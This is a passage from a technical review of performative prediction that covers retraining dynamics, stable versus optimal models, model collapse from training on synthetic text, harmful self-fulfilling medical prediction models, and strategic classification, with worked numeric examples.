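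A second result needs no unproved assumption, because it bounds the number of retrainings rather than computing time. In each retraining, an algorithm may submit any model and receives the exact best fit to the data that model produces. Anagnostides and colleagues show that, in the worst case, every such algorithm needs a number of retrainings that grows exponentially with the number of parameters, d, even for a fixed tolerance.

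Both results concern the worst case, and the populations in the proofs do not resemble borrowers or patients. People's reactions have more structure when they change their features to get a better result from a known classifier. Anagnostides and colleagues suspect that finding a stable model may be easier in the usual version of that problem, but they leave the question open. They also extend PPAD-hardness to other bounded ranges of parameters, such as a cap on the overall size of the weights, but that proof requires an exponentially small tolerance.

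### Randomizing among models

Farina and Perdomo get around both obstacles, the missing stable model and the hard search, by letting the institution choose among several models at random. Their guarantee for retraining on all past data is one case of a more general theorem about learners with no regret. A learner's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight:

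Regret = Σ ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − min over φ of Σ ℓ(zₜ; φ).

A learner has no regret if this quantity, divided by T, shrinks towards zero whatever data arrive, even if an opponent sees each model before choosing the next data point. A population that reacts to the deployed model is a special case of such an opponent, and usually a less hostile one.

The theorem covers any such learner that makes its updates without randomness and has a bounded loss. Choosing uniformly among the T models that it deployed gives a mixture that is stable to within Regret/T, on average over the samples. The proof compares the learner with a fixed rival φ:

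1. In round t, the learner commits to θₜ before the data point zₜ arrives from D(θₜ). The rival's advantage on that point therefore equals its expected advantage on D(θₜ), plus noise that averages to zero.
2. Over all rounds, the rival's average advantage on the points that arrived is at most Regret/T, by the definition of regret.
3. Since the noise averages out, the rival's expected advantage on the data from the whole mixture is also at most Regret/T.

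The argument makes no assumption about how D(θ) depends on θ, so the reaction may be strong, abrupt or both.

In the clinic example, fitting each model to all past outcomes means setting θ to their average. Starting from 0, the clinic deploys 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on. Every other model is at most 1/2 and makes everyone ill, while the others are above 1/2 and keep everyone healthy. So half of the outcomes in the mixture are 1 and half are 0, and the best single model for this data is 1/2, with a loss of 0.25. The mixture's loss is 0.19 higher than that after 10 rounds and 0.025 higher after 100.

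Random choice alone wouldn't achieve this. If the clinic picked at random between 0 and 1, the two models that plain retraining produces, its loss would be 1 every time, because each prediction would be as wrong as possible. Averaging over past outcomes brings the models close to 1/2, where the mixture is also nearly optimal.

Gradient descent with an update after every data point also has no regret. For a loss that is convex but not strongly convex, the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. This bound applies to the earlier linear loss, on which plain retraining never settled. With a slightly more elaborate method, the gap is proportional to d·log(T)/T for squared and logistic losses, without any penalty on large parameters.

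The theorem also covers several institutions whose models affect the same people, such as competing navigation apps. An earlier guarantee for that case required the squares of the institutions' values of ρ to add up to less than 1, so 25 institutions with ρ = 0.2 each would be too many. Farina and Perdomo require only that each institution have no regret. However, the stable mixture consists of whole rounds, so to use it, the institutions would have to pick the same past round at random and all redeploy their models from that round.

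Even for one institution, a stable mixture is a weaker guarantee than a stable model. Two identical applicants may get different credit scores because the bank drew a different model for each. Stability also applies only to the mixture as a whole, so any one model in it may poorly fit the data that arise when it is used. For example, the clinic's model θ = 1/2 predicts an even chance of illness, but everyone falls ill whenever the clinic uses it.

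Sometimes no mixture is perfectly stable. Suppose θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome z is −1 for negative θ and 1 otherwise, and the loss is 1 + zθ. An even mixture of −a and a has a gap of a, which the institution can make as small as it likes. Removing the gap completely would require a = 0, but then every outcome would be 1 and the model −1 would do better.

The loss must also be convex. In their later paper on deployments, Farina and Perdomo give an example with the loss 1 − (z − θ)², which falls as the prediction θ moves away from the outcome z. Deployment, however, makes the outcome equal to the prediction. Whatever mixture of predictions the institution chooses, either 0 or 1 would have had a loss at least 1/4 lower. Their regret bounds therefore don't cover ordinary neural networks, whose loss isn't convex in the parameters.

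### The number of deployments

A no-regret learner may need many deployments. For a loss that is merely convex, gradient descent needs on the order of 1/τ² deployments to reach a tolerance of τ, or a million for τ = 0.001. Farina and Perdomo's later algorithm needs about d·log(1/τ), where d is the number of parameters. For ten parameters and the same tolerance, that is about 70 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number for gradient descent but adds only about seven for the later algorithm.

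The algorithm deploys a model near the middle of the region it is still considering and uses the new data to estimate the average slope of the loss. It then discards the half of the region that lies uphill. Once the region is small enough, it computes how often the mixture should use each deployed model, without deploying anything further. For a convex loss, the procedure needs on the order of d/τ² data points in total.

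No algorithm can do much better when the tolerance is below about 1/d. Farina and Perdomo prove this by adapting the classic problem of finding the lowest point of an unknown convex function by querying only its height and slope at chosen points. They construct a population whose data, after θ is deployed, are exactly the function's height and slope at θ. A stable mixture would reveal the lowest point, and earlier work had shown that finding this point takes on the order of d·log(1/τ) queries.

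The comparison reverses for very large models and loose tolerances. With a million parameters and τ = 0.1, d·log(1/τ) is over two million, while 1/τ² is 100. The constants depend on the problem, but gradient descent may need far fewer releases in this range.

When ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a single stable model. Averaging can raise the loss because the population reacts differently to the averaged model than to the separate models. But it also lowers the loss, because a strongly convex loss is lower at the averaged parameters than the average loss of the separate models. The first effect grows with εβ and the second with γ, so the second is at least as large as the first exactly when ρ is at most 1. The argument needs a slightly stronger kind of stability than the definition of a stable mixture requires, but the algorithm provides this stronger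 stability if each deployment yields enough data.

The clinic shows how averaging fails when the reaction jumps. After 100 rounds, the average of its models is about 0.51. Deploying that model keeps every patient healthy, so the best fit to the resulting data is 0.

### Retraining towards a signal the model can't change

Hardt keeps a single model and instead assumes more about the population. In his main case, the average outcome for a person or item with features x is

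a·f\*(x) + b·h(x),

where f\* is a signal that no model affects, h is the deployed model's prediction, and the numbers a and b are the strengths of the signal and the feedback. In his video example, f\* is the video's quality, and b measures how much a higher predicted watch time raises the actual one.

The platform retrains with squared loss plus a penalty of λ times the squared prediction. If fₜ is the model deployed in round t, the next one is

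fₜ₊₁ = (a·f\* + b·fₜ)/(1 + λ).

When the absolute value of b is less than 1 + λ, retraining converges to a/(1 + λ − b) times the signal, and each round multiplies the error by b/(1 + λ).

If a = 1, b = 3 and λ = 6, the feedback is three times as strong as the signal. A model that starts by always predicting 0 will predict 0.143, 0.204 and 0.230 times the signal after its first three rounds of retraining. Its predictions approach 0.25 times the signal, and the distance from that limit shrinks to 3/7 of its previous size each round. Without the penalty, the multiples would be 0, 1, 4, 13 and 40, and they would keep growing without bound.

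As in the earlier linear example, the penalty works by lowering ρ. Here b corresponds to ε, and the penalty raises the curvature γ from 2 to 14, which lowers ρ from 3 to 3/7. Hardt also describes where retraining ends up. He allows deployment to change how often each kind of video appears in the data by any amount, as long as no kind disappears.

The limit isn't a stable model for the original loss. With b = 3, the only stable model without a penalty is −0.5 times the signal. For a video of quality 1, it predicts −0.5, which matches the outcome of 1 + 3 × (−0.5) = −0.5. Its forecasts are correct on average, but they rank the videos in reverse order of quality. The penalized model ranks the videos correctly but predicts 0.25 for the same video, while the outcome is 1 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.75, seven times the prediction. This example illustrates a warning by Anagnostides and colleagues that a larger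 penalty may eliminate the equilibria that mattered.

A platform that only ranks videos needs only the order of its predictions, not their size. Hardt shows that it can rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round, without a penalty. The model's direction then converges to the signal's for positive feedback of any strength, unless it starts exactly opposite. Each round multiplies the tangent of half the angle between them by at most b/(a + b). If clicks depend 90% on display and 10% on quality, that factor is 0.9, and a model that starts at a right angle to the signal comes within about 11 degrees of it after 22 rounds.

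The ranking is reliable only if the feedback is equally strong for every video. Suppose one video has quality 1 and no feedback, while another has quality 0.8 and feedback of 3. With λ = 6, the first video's prediction converges to 1/7 ≈ 0.143 and the second's to 0.8/4 = 0.2, so the worse video ranks higher. The platform must also choose a penalty larger than b − 1 without knowing b, although it can calculate b from two successive retrainings if the formula is exact. These results assume that the outcome responds in proportion to the prediction, so they don't cover the clinic's jump.

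### Language models trained on model output

Language models write a growing share of the text on the internet, and later models train on it. Hardt treats this as another feedback loop, with human text as the signal. Suppose a share r of each round's training data is real text and the rest comes from the latest model. If each new model exactly reproduces the word frequencies of its training data, its difference from real text is multiplied by 1 − r each round. With 10% real text, an initial error falls to a tenth in about 22 rounds.

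The share of real text can decline, provided that the shares sum to infinity over all rounds. A share of 1/t in round t is enough, but 1/t² isn't. Keeping all the old data makes convergence much slower, because the errors of early models stay in the pool. If real text makes up a constant share r of what each round adds, the error falls like t⁻ʳ. Reducing the error tenfold then takes 100 times as many rounds at r = 0.5, and ten billion times as many at r = 0.1.

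With no real text, Hardt's model never changes after the first round, but only because it assumes unlimited data. A word that makes up 0.1% of a text has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000 words. A model that learned only from that sample would never produce the word, and neither would any later model trained only on its output. Researchers call this gradual loss of variety and quality model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes it as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that it happens with repeated sampling from a bell curve and finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the result.

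Researchers still disagree about how much real text is enough in practice. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small, fixed shares of real text don't stop the decline and that the necessary amount is larger than earlier work implied. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt further improvement. That result is compatible with Hardt's, because a training loop can settle at a lower quality than clean data would have allowed.

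Experiments on language models are more encouraging than some of these proofs. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that mixing natural text with the right kind and proportion of synthetic text brought substantial benefits, although textbook-style synthetic text led to patterns typical of collapse. The experiments covered only one round of training on synthetic text, so they don't test whether errors die out or build up over many rounds.

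## Is a stable model a good model?

A bank that retrains its credit score until the score stops changing has a stable model, but it still doesn't know whether a different score would have had a lower performative risk, or whether borrowers are better off than they would have been without the score. A model can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another.

### The distance between stable and optimal models

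In the coin example, the stable model is 0.267 and the optimal one is 0.4. Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that this kind of gap must be small if the population reacts weakly. Their bound uses the sensitivity ε, the curvature γ and the loss's Lipschitz constant L, which is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. The distance between any stable model and any optimal one is at most

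2Lε/γ.

To see why, call this distance d. The stable model minimizes a strongly convex loss on the data it produces, so the optimal model's loss on that data is higher by at least γd²/2. Deploying the optimal model instead shifts the data by at most εd, which can lower its loss by at most Lεd. This reduction must be at least as large as the extra loss, because otherwise the stable model would have the lower performative risk. So γd²/2 ≤ Lεd, which gives d ≤ 2Lε/γ.

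For the coin, suppose θ is at most 1/2, so that every forecast is a valid probability. Changing the outcome from heads to tails then changes the loss by at most 1, so L is 1 and the bound is 2 × 0.25/2 = 0.25. The actual gap is 0.133. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) describes such a gap as intrinsic to the problem, so a better retraining algorithm would not close it.

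The bound is often too loose to help. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which deploying θ makes every outcome z equal to εθ, and a model φ has the loss −βφz + (γ/2)φ². The stable model is 0. Here L is β times the largest allowed |θ|, so the bound is 2ρ times the largest allowed |θ|. Once ρ exceeds 1/2, every available model is within that distance of the stable one.

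Above that value of ρ, the stable model is also the worst one. For example, if β = γ = 1, ε = 0.75 and θ is between −1 and 1, the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at the stable point, θ = 0. Retraining from θ = 1 gives 0.75, then 0.5625, and so on towards 0, while the performative risk rises from −0.25 to −0.141, then −0.079, approaching 0. Since ρ is 0.75, the theorem guarantees that retraining converges, but every round makes the model worse. Widening the range of θ can make the gap in risk between the stable model and the best one arbitrarily large. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a critical limitation of methods that aim for stability.

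Retraining can also miss a forecast's effect on how much outcomes vary. In a version of another example by Miller and colleagues, the average outcome is always 10, but the standard deviation is half the forecast. With squared loss, retraining immediately gives a forecast of 10, which has an average loss of 5² = 25. A forecast of 8 is 2 below the average outcome, which adds 2² = 4 to the average loss, but it lowers the standard deviation to 4, which adds only 4² = 16. The total is 20, the lowest possible average loss.

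In one extreme case, the average outcome always equals the prediction, and the spread of outcomes grows with the prediction. Every model is then stable, but only the one that always predicts 0 is optimal.

### What the optimal model does to the coin

The coin example shows where the optimal model's advantage comes from. This table gives the forecast for a coin with mark +1, and the forecasts for mark −1 mirror it. The performative risk is the toss's randomness plus the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance.

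| Model | θ | Forecast of heads | True chance | Randomness | Squared gap | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit | 0.2 | 0.700 | 0.750 | 0.188 | 0.003 | 0.190 |
| Stable | 0.267 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.179 | 0 | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 0.4 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.160 | 0.010 | 0.170 |

Only the stable model is calibrated, meaning that heads come up as often as it predicts. The optimal model overstates the chance of heads by ten percentage points, which adds 0.010 to its loss. But it also makes the coin more lopsided, which reduces the loss from randomness by 0.019 compared with the stable model.

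In the loan version of the coin example, 80% of applicants with the warning sign default under the optimal model, compared with 76.7% under the stable one, a difference of 33 defaults per 1,000 such applicants. Applicants without the sign benefit by the same amount, with a default rate of 20% under the optimal model instead of 23.3%. A bank that ignored the warning sign (θ = 0) would have a performative risk of 0.25, the highest of the three models, but only 70% of applicants with the sign would default. Across these models, the lower the performative risk, the more applicants with the warning sign default.

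The same thing can happen when a prediction leads to help. Suppose heads stands for dropping out of school, and a higher predicted risk brings more support, so the feedback is −0.25. The stable model (θ = 0.16) correctly predicts that 66% of flagged students will drop out. The optimal model (θ = 0.133) predicts 63.3%, but 66.7% drop out. Understating the risk lowers the loss because students then get less support, and effective support makes their outcomes harder to predict.

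### When performative risk is not a bowl

The coin's performative risk, 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², is convex (bowl-shaped) only when ε is below 1/2. When ε is above 1/2, the coefficient of θ² is negative and the risk is concave (hill-shaped). The loss is still smooth and strongly convex, though, and retraining still converges for any ε below 1. Perdomo and colleagues used this case to show that a smooth, strongly convex loss doesn't guarantee a convex performative risk.

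For example, let μ = 0.02, so that the mark barely predicts the outcome by itself, and let ε = 0.6, with θ between −1/2 and 1/2. Retraining converges to θ = 0.05, where the risk is 0.248, close to the maximum of 0.252 at θ = −0.1. The risk is lower at both ends of the range, 0.18 at θ = 1/2 and 0.22 at θ = −1/2, because the forecasts there turn the mark into a strong predictor. A coin with mark +1 lands heads 82% of the time at θ = 1/2 and 22% of the time at θ = −1/2. A forecaster who starts below θ = −0.1 and changes θ in small steps that always reduce the risk ends up at −1/2, where the risk is higher than at 1/2.

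Miller and colleagues found conditions that rule out such hills. The performative risk is convex if ρ is at most 1/2 and the population satisfies a condition they call mixture dominance. This condition concerns any two models and a third whose parameters are a weighted average of theirs. Any fixed model's average loss on the third model's data must be no higher than its average loss on a mixture of the first two models' data with the same weights. The coin satisfies this because its chance of heads is linear in θ. Between ρ = 1/2 and ρ = 1, retraining is guaranteed to converge, but the performative risk may have several low points.

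For some populations, the performative risk is convex no matter how strongly they react to the model. In one example, predicting a large winning margin discourages people from voting, which shifts the actual margin by an amount linear in θ. With squared loss, the risk is convex for a shift of any size.

### Searching for the optimum

Retraining doesn't account for how a new model would change the data. The institution observes this effect only for models it has deployed, so it generally can't find the optimum from stored data alone.

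Retraining can settle on a price that isn't the most profitable. Suppose a shop sells 12 − 2p units at price p and can charge at most 5. At a price of 5, it sells two units and earns 10. Retraining treats those two sales as fixed, so it keeps the price at 5, even though a price of 3 would sell six units and earn 18.

Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, simulated a version with five goods, in which retraining kept every price at its maximum. Their method, performative gradient descent, found prices that earned more. It estimates how the population responds to each parameter by comparing data from recent deployments, then adds this effect to the ordinary slope of the loss. The comparison needs at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters. The institution must also know the general form of the distribution, for example that demand follows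 a bell curve whose average depends on the prices. The method's guarantee requires the performative risk to be convex.

In a simulation of spammers adapting to a filter, the method had about 9% lower performative risk than repeated gradient descent. The simulated data fit the method's assumptions, so the experiments don't show how well it works when those assumptions are wrong. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021), by the same researchers, extends the method to populations that take time to adapt.

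#### Modelling the response

An institution can also learn how the population responds before choosing a model. Miller and colleagues do this for populations whose data shift in proportion to θ. The institution deploys random models and estimates the shift by linear regression. It also deploys a model with all parameters at zero to collect data without the shift, then computes the optimum from these data and the estimated shift. Getting within τ of the lowest risk takes on the order of d/τ data points if the model has d parameters and each data point has about d dimensions. General-purpose methods, which deploy slightly altered models and compare their losses, need about d²/τ². With ten parameters and τ = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the regression method needs 1,000 data points and the general-purpose methods need a million.

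On the credit-scoring simulator, the two-stage method converged after a few thousand samples, while a general-purpose method had not fully converged after a million. The test favored the two-stage method because the simulated applicants shift their features exactly as it assumes. Miller and colleagues also found that the two-stage method predicted defaults more accurately than retraining at ε = 0.0001, and they took this as evidence that stable models perform worse. But at that setting a weight of 1 moves a feature by only a ten-thousandth of its standard deviation, so the stable and optimal models should be almost identical. The difference in accuracy probably reflects how well each algorithm had converged.

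Lin and Zrnic (2023) proved in *Plug-in Performative Optimization* that, even if the response model is wrong, the extra risk is at most twice the sum of a statistical error and a misspecification error. The statistical error shrinks roughly like 1/√n with n data points for a broad class of problems. The misspecification error comes from the response model having the wrong form, and it remains however much data is collected. If a share p of people behave unpredictably and the response model describes everyone else correctly, the misspecification error is at most proportional to p.

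Lin and Zrnic use a coin with no mark to illustrate that a somewhat wrong response model can still lead to a good decision. The forecast θ is the predicted chance of heads, between 0 and 1. Suppose the true chance is 0.5 + 0.2θ + 0.1θ², but the forecaster assumes a straight line, 0.5 + bθ. With plenty of data from random forecasts, b comes out at 0.275, and the best forecast under the assumed line is 0.806. The true optimum is 1, but the risk is only about 0.005 higher at 0.806. Lin and Zrnic warn that the approach may be of little use when the institution knows very little about how people respond, and that a coarse response model may misrepresent some demographic groups. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the approach to several institutions whose models affect one another's data.

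#### Exploring without a response model

Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, require neither a response model nor a convex risk. They adapt bandit algorithms, which are named after slot machines and balance trying new options against using the best one found so far. They measure the cost of learning by performative regret:

Regret = Σ [PR(θₜ) − min over φ of PR(φ)].

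The no-regret learners that lead to stable mixtures are compared with an alternative model φ on the data that actually arrived. The regret here instead uses φ's loss on the data that deploying φ would have produced, so a forecaster who keeps the stable coin model adds about 0.009 to it every round.

An ordinary bandit algorithm learns only the risk of the model it deployed. But the institution also has the data collected after deployment, so it can calculate any other model's loss on that data. The other model's performative risk differs from this loss by at most Lε times the distance between the two models.

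For the coin, suppose the forecaster has deployed only the stable model, with a risk of 0.179, and knows that L is 1 and ε is 0.25. On the data from that deployment, the model θ = 0 has a loss of 0.25, so its performative risk is at least 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.267 = 0.183. This is higher than 0.179, so the forecaster can reject the model without deploying it. The model θ = 0.4 has a loss of 0.197 on the same data, but its performative risk could be as low as 0.163, so it is worth trying.

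These bounds rule out many models when the feedback is weak, so the search needs few deployments. With strong feedback, the guaranteed improvement is very slow. The guaranteed gap in risk after T deployments shrinks like T^(−1/(d+2)), where d is at most the number of parameters and can be much smaller on easy problems. With d = 10, halving that gap takes 4,096 times as many deployments.

Experimenting with predictions also harms some of the people who receive them. A bank that assigns random credit scores to learn how applicants react will charge some of them the wrong interest rate.

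### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Performative risk measures how well a model predicts, and in medicine a model can predict well because it has harmed patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects, so it decides to treat only those with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they don't get radiotherapy. But they are the ones who would have benefited, because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation.

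Suppose the hospital used to give everyone radiotherapy, and 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survived for six months. Radiotherapy makes no difference to survival in the slow group, but without it only 20% of the fast group survive. A model fitted to the old records predicts 60% and 40%, and the hospital now treats only patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 50%. The fast group no longer gets radiotherapy, so its survival falls to 20%.

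Researchers often judge such models by the AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen survivor higher than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more die within six months. Yet the model seems to have improved, because the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 if half of all patients have fast-growing tumours.

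Van Amsterdam and colleagues state the conditions formally for two groups of patients. They assume that doctors used to treat either everyone or no one, and now treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. They also assume that the new policy treats only one of the groups and that the mix of patients stays the same. A model is harmful to a group if using it takes away a treatment that helped the group or introduces one that hurts it. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC doesn't fall after deployment. This is guaranteed if no outcome is certain and treatment doesn't lower the probability of the predicted outcome in either group. So when the outcome is survival and everyone used to get a helpful treatment, the model is both harmful and self-fulfilling, however accurate it was on the old records.

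A beneficial model can have the opposite problem. Suppose that before a model is introduced, no one receives a heart drug, and heart attacks occur in 40% of a high-risk group and 10% of a low-risk group. Doctors then use the model to give the drug to the high-risk group, whose rate falls to 12%. If the groups are the same size, the model's AUC drops from 0.70 to 0.53, because the drug has removed most of the difference in risk between them. A hospital that watched only the AUC might withdraw a model whose use prevents 28 heart attacks per 100 high-risk patients.

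Checking calibration doesn't show whether a model is good either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model in their setting is calibrated both before and after deployment, then using it made no difference to outcomes, because for each group either the treatment stayed the same or the treatment had no effect. Poor calibration after deployment therefore shows that something changed, but not whether patients were better or worse off. The cancer and heart models both predicted 40%, and the results were 20% and 12%, respectively.

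Retraining makes the cancer example worse. The new model predicts 60% and 20%, which matches the latest data exactly, so the hospital continues to withhold radiotherapy from the fast group. This model is calibrated and performatively stable, even though using it leads to more deaths. With squared loss it is also performatively optimal, partly because an outcome with a 20% chance is easier to predict than one with a 40% chance.

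The formal setting is deliberately simple, and the paper reports no measured harm from a real model. Its simulations suggest that the problem doesn't require extreme treatment effects, and in some of them the AUC of a harmful model rose by more than 0.1. Doctors follow the practice it warns about when they use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that give the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Such trials directly measure whether the model helps patients, which its AUC and calibration can't establish.

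### The case for each goal

An institution that aims for stability gets forecasts that people can take at face value, provided the model is flexible enough to fit the data. Perdomo and colleagues describe such forecasts as calibrated to the outcomes that follow from acting on them. A flagged applicant whose stable forecast is 76.7% has that chance of default, whereas the optimal forecast of 90% is deliberately inaccurate. Kehrenberg and colleagues add that stability is easier to certify and that the main algorithms require only retraining. The institution doesn't have to try out unusual models on people, and it has no reason to make people more predictable. Aiming for the lowest performative risk, by contrast, can reward a system for changing its users or its data.

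But a stable model can still change the outcomes it predicts. The stable credit score raises flagged applicants' default rate from 70% to 76.7%, even though its forecasts are correct. Perdomo (2025) proved that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence them, but also that such predictions are often undesirable. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) studies networks of people who respond to predictions about one another. It finds that when the feedback is strong, several accurate outcomes can exist, with different levels of social welfare. Choosing the better one therefore requires a criterion other than accuracy.

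The strongest reason to optimize is that the institution can include people's welfare in the objective. If the bank adds a penalty of 0.4 times the default rate among flagged applicants, the optimal θ falls from 0.4 to 0.3. Raising the multiplier to 0.8 lowers it to 0.2. Retraining still ends at 0.267 in both cases. Miller and colleagues point out that such a penalty has no effect on retraining, because retraining treats the latest data as fixed, which makes the penalty the same for every candidate model.

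The case for choosing the optimal model over the stable one depends on what the institution optimizes. If a bank counts only prediction errors, the optimal credit score causes more defaults among flagged applicants than the stable one. A large enough penalty on defaults reverses this, but the bank must decide how much a default should count and find out how defaults respond to its score.

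## What happens when people adapt to the classifier?

To find the optimal model, an institution must know how people would respond to models it has never deployed. Strategic classification predicts these responses by assuming that people know the rule, want a favorable decision, and change their features whenever the benefit outweighs the effort and expense. For example, students retake entrance exams, borrowers open or close credit cards before applying for a loan, and sellers reword their listings to suit AI shopping agents.

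Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters set out the standard model in *Strategic Classification* (2016), as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier f, which equals 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The Contestant, who stands for the whole population, then moves each person from their real features x to the features x′ that maximize

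f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where c is the cost of the change. This choice is the person's best response. The Jury wants its decision to match the person's true label, which depends on x. Moving therefore changes how people look to the Jury but not whether they deserve acceptance.

The cost function determines the distribution map. D(θ) is the original population with each person's features replaced by their best response to the classifier θ and their true label unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues use this construction in their credit-scoring simulation. As Anagnostides and colleagues point out, a performatively optimal model is then a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a move while anticipating the other's response. A stable model corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, in which the institution only responds to what people are already doing.

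### A threshold that climbs

In a simple example, there is one person at every score from 0 to 1.50, in steps of 0.05. The 19 people with scores of 0.60 or more are qualified, and the other 12 are not. The institution accepts anyone who presents a score of at least t. A person gains 1 from being accepted and loses 2 for each unit they raise their score, so people will raise their scores by up to 0.5 to get in, assuming they do so even when the gain and loss are equal.

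Before anyone adapts, a threshold of 0.60 makes no errors. Once the institution publishes it, the ten people with scores from 0.10 to 0.55 all present 0.60 and get in. The new data show eleven people at 0.60, only one of whom is qualified. Retraining raises the threshold to 0.65, which would make one error on those data instead of ten. People adapt again, and nine unqualified and two qualified people present 0.65, so retraining raises the threshold to 0.70.

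The threshold climbs one step per round until it reaches 0.85, where five unqualified and six qualified people present the same score. Going higher would turn away six qualified people to keep out five unqualified ones, so retraining stops. Nobody now presents a score between 0.35 and 0.80, so every threshold from 0.35 to 0.85 makes the same five errors on the latest data. This assumes that the institution keeps its current threshold when there is a tie. If it chose a lower one, the climb would begin again.

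The optimal threshold is 1.10, which makes no errors. An unqualified person at 0.55 would have to spend 1.10 to reach it, more than the 1 that acceptance is worth, so that person doesn't move. A qualified person at 0.60 spends exactly 1 and is accepted. Every threshold from 0.85 to 1.10 is stable, and retraining that starts below this range stops at 0.85, the least accurate of them. The theorem that guarantees a single stable model doesn't apply here, because a loss that counts errors is neither smooth nor strongly convex.

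### The cost of keeping out gamers

The optimal threshold is accurate because it makes qualified people pay to prove themselves.

| Threshold | Unqualified people accepted | Total cost to unqualified people | Total cost to qualified people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 10 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 1.10 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |

Ten people raise their scores in each case, at a total cost of 5.5. Raising the threshold shifts this cost from unqualified to qualified people. At a threshold of 1.10, the person with a score of 0.60 spends as much as acceptance is worth, so they end up no better off than if the institution had rejected them.

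*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Smitha Milli, John Miller, Anca Dragan and Moritz Hardt, 2019) defines the social burden of a classifier as the average cost to qualified people of getting accepted. In the example, it rises from 0 to 0.08 and then to 0.29. The paper proves that, under fairly general assumptions about costs, making a classifier more accurate against gaming can raise this burden but cannot lower it. The burden can also fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, who may find it harder to change their features.

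When some people can raise their scores more than others, a higher threshold may not improve accuracy. Suppose two people have each score, one who can raise it by 0.5 and one who can't raise it at all. A threshold of 0.60 lets in ten unqualified people who can raise their scores. A threshold of 1.10 keeps them out but rejects ten qualified people who can't raise theirs. Every threshold in between also makes ten errors, so the choice of threshold changes only which people are misclassified.

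### Gaming and real improvement

The standard model assumes that a person's effort never makes them more qualified. But a student who studies for an entrance exam may learn something useful, and a borrower who pays off debts to raise a credit score may become more likely to repay the next loan.

If everyone who climbs to 0.60 in the example really becomes qualified, the original threshold makes no errors and raises the number of qualified people from 19 to 29. The threshold of 1.10 also makes no errors, but no unqualified person can reach it, so nobody improves enough to qualify. An institution that looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer the original threshold.

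People's scores are the same whether they have gamed the rule or improved, and the difference shows only later, for example in whether borrowers repay. To predict that difference, the institution needs to know which features cause the outcome. John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt proved in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020) that any general procedure for designing classifiers that reward improvement must solve a causal inference problem. Features that predict the outcome well can be useless for encouraging improvement. For example, the number of books in a child's home may predict grades, but rewarding parents for buying books won't necessarily raise the child's grades.

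A target must also be close enough to be worth the effort. In the example, even 0.60 is too far for the people with scores of 0 and 0.05, so they don't try. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (Naggita, 2026) develops methods for setting reachable targets that maximize total improvement, and for classifying people who can both improve and game the classifier.

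### When some people don't respond

Real people may not know the rule, may misread it or may not bother to respond. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Meena Jagadeesan, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt, 2021) showed that, in its setting, no stable model exists if any share of the population, however small, isn't perfectly strategic.

The threshold example shows why. Suppose there are ten people at each score, and one of the ten always presents their real score. Retraining again raises the threshold from 0.60 to 0.85. But now the data include five qualified people with scores from 0.60 to 0.80 whom the institution rejected because they didn't raise their scores. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 would correct those five errors without adding any on the latest data, because everyone who can raise their score now presents either at least 0.85 or less than 0.35.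 Retraining therefore lowers the threshold to 0.60, people adapt, and the cycle repeats.

Perfect best responses also make people bunch exactly at the threshold, a pattern that real data often lack. Jagadeesan and her co-authors propose a noisy response model, in which people respond to a slightly inaccurate version of the rule. This spreads out the bunching and makes the population's reaction change more smoothly as the rule changes. They show that, under this assumption, stable models exist under a wider range of conditions and the optimal rule imposes a lower social burden. An institution that assumes perfect gaming may therefore set its threshold higher than it needs to, which burdens qualified people.

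### Who moves first?

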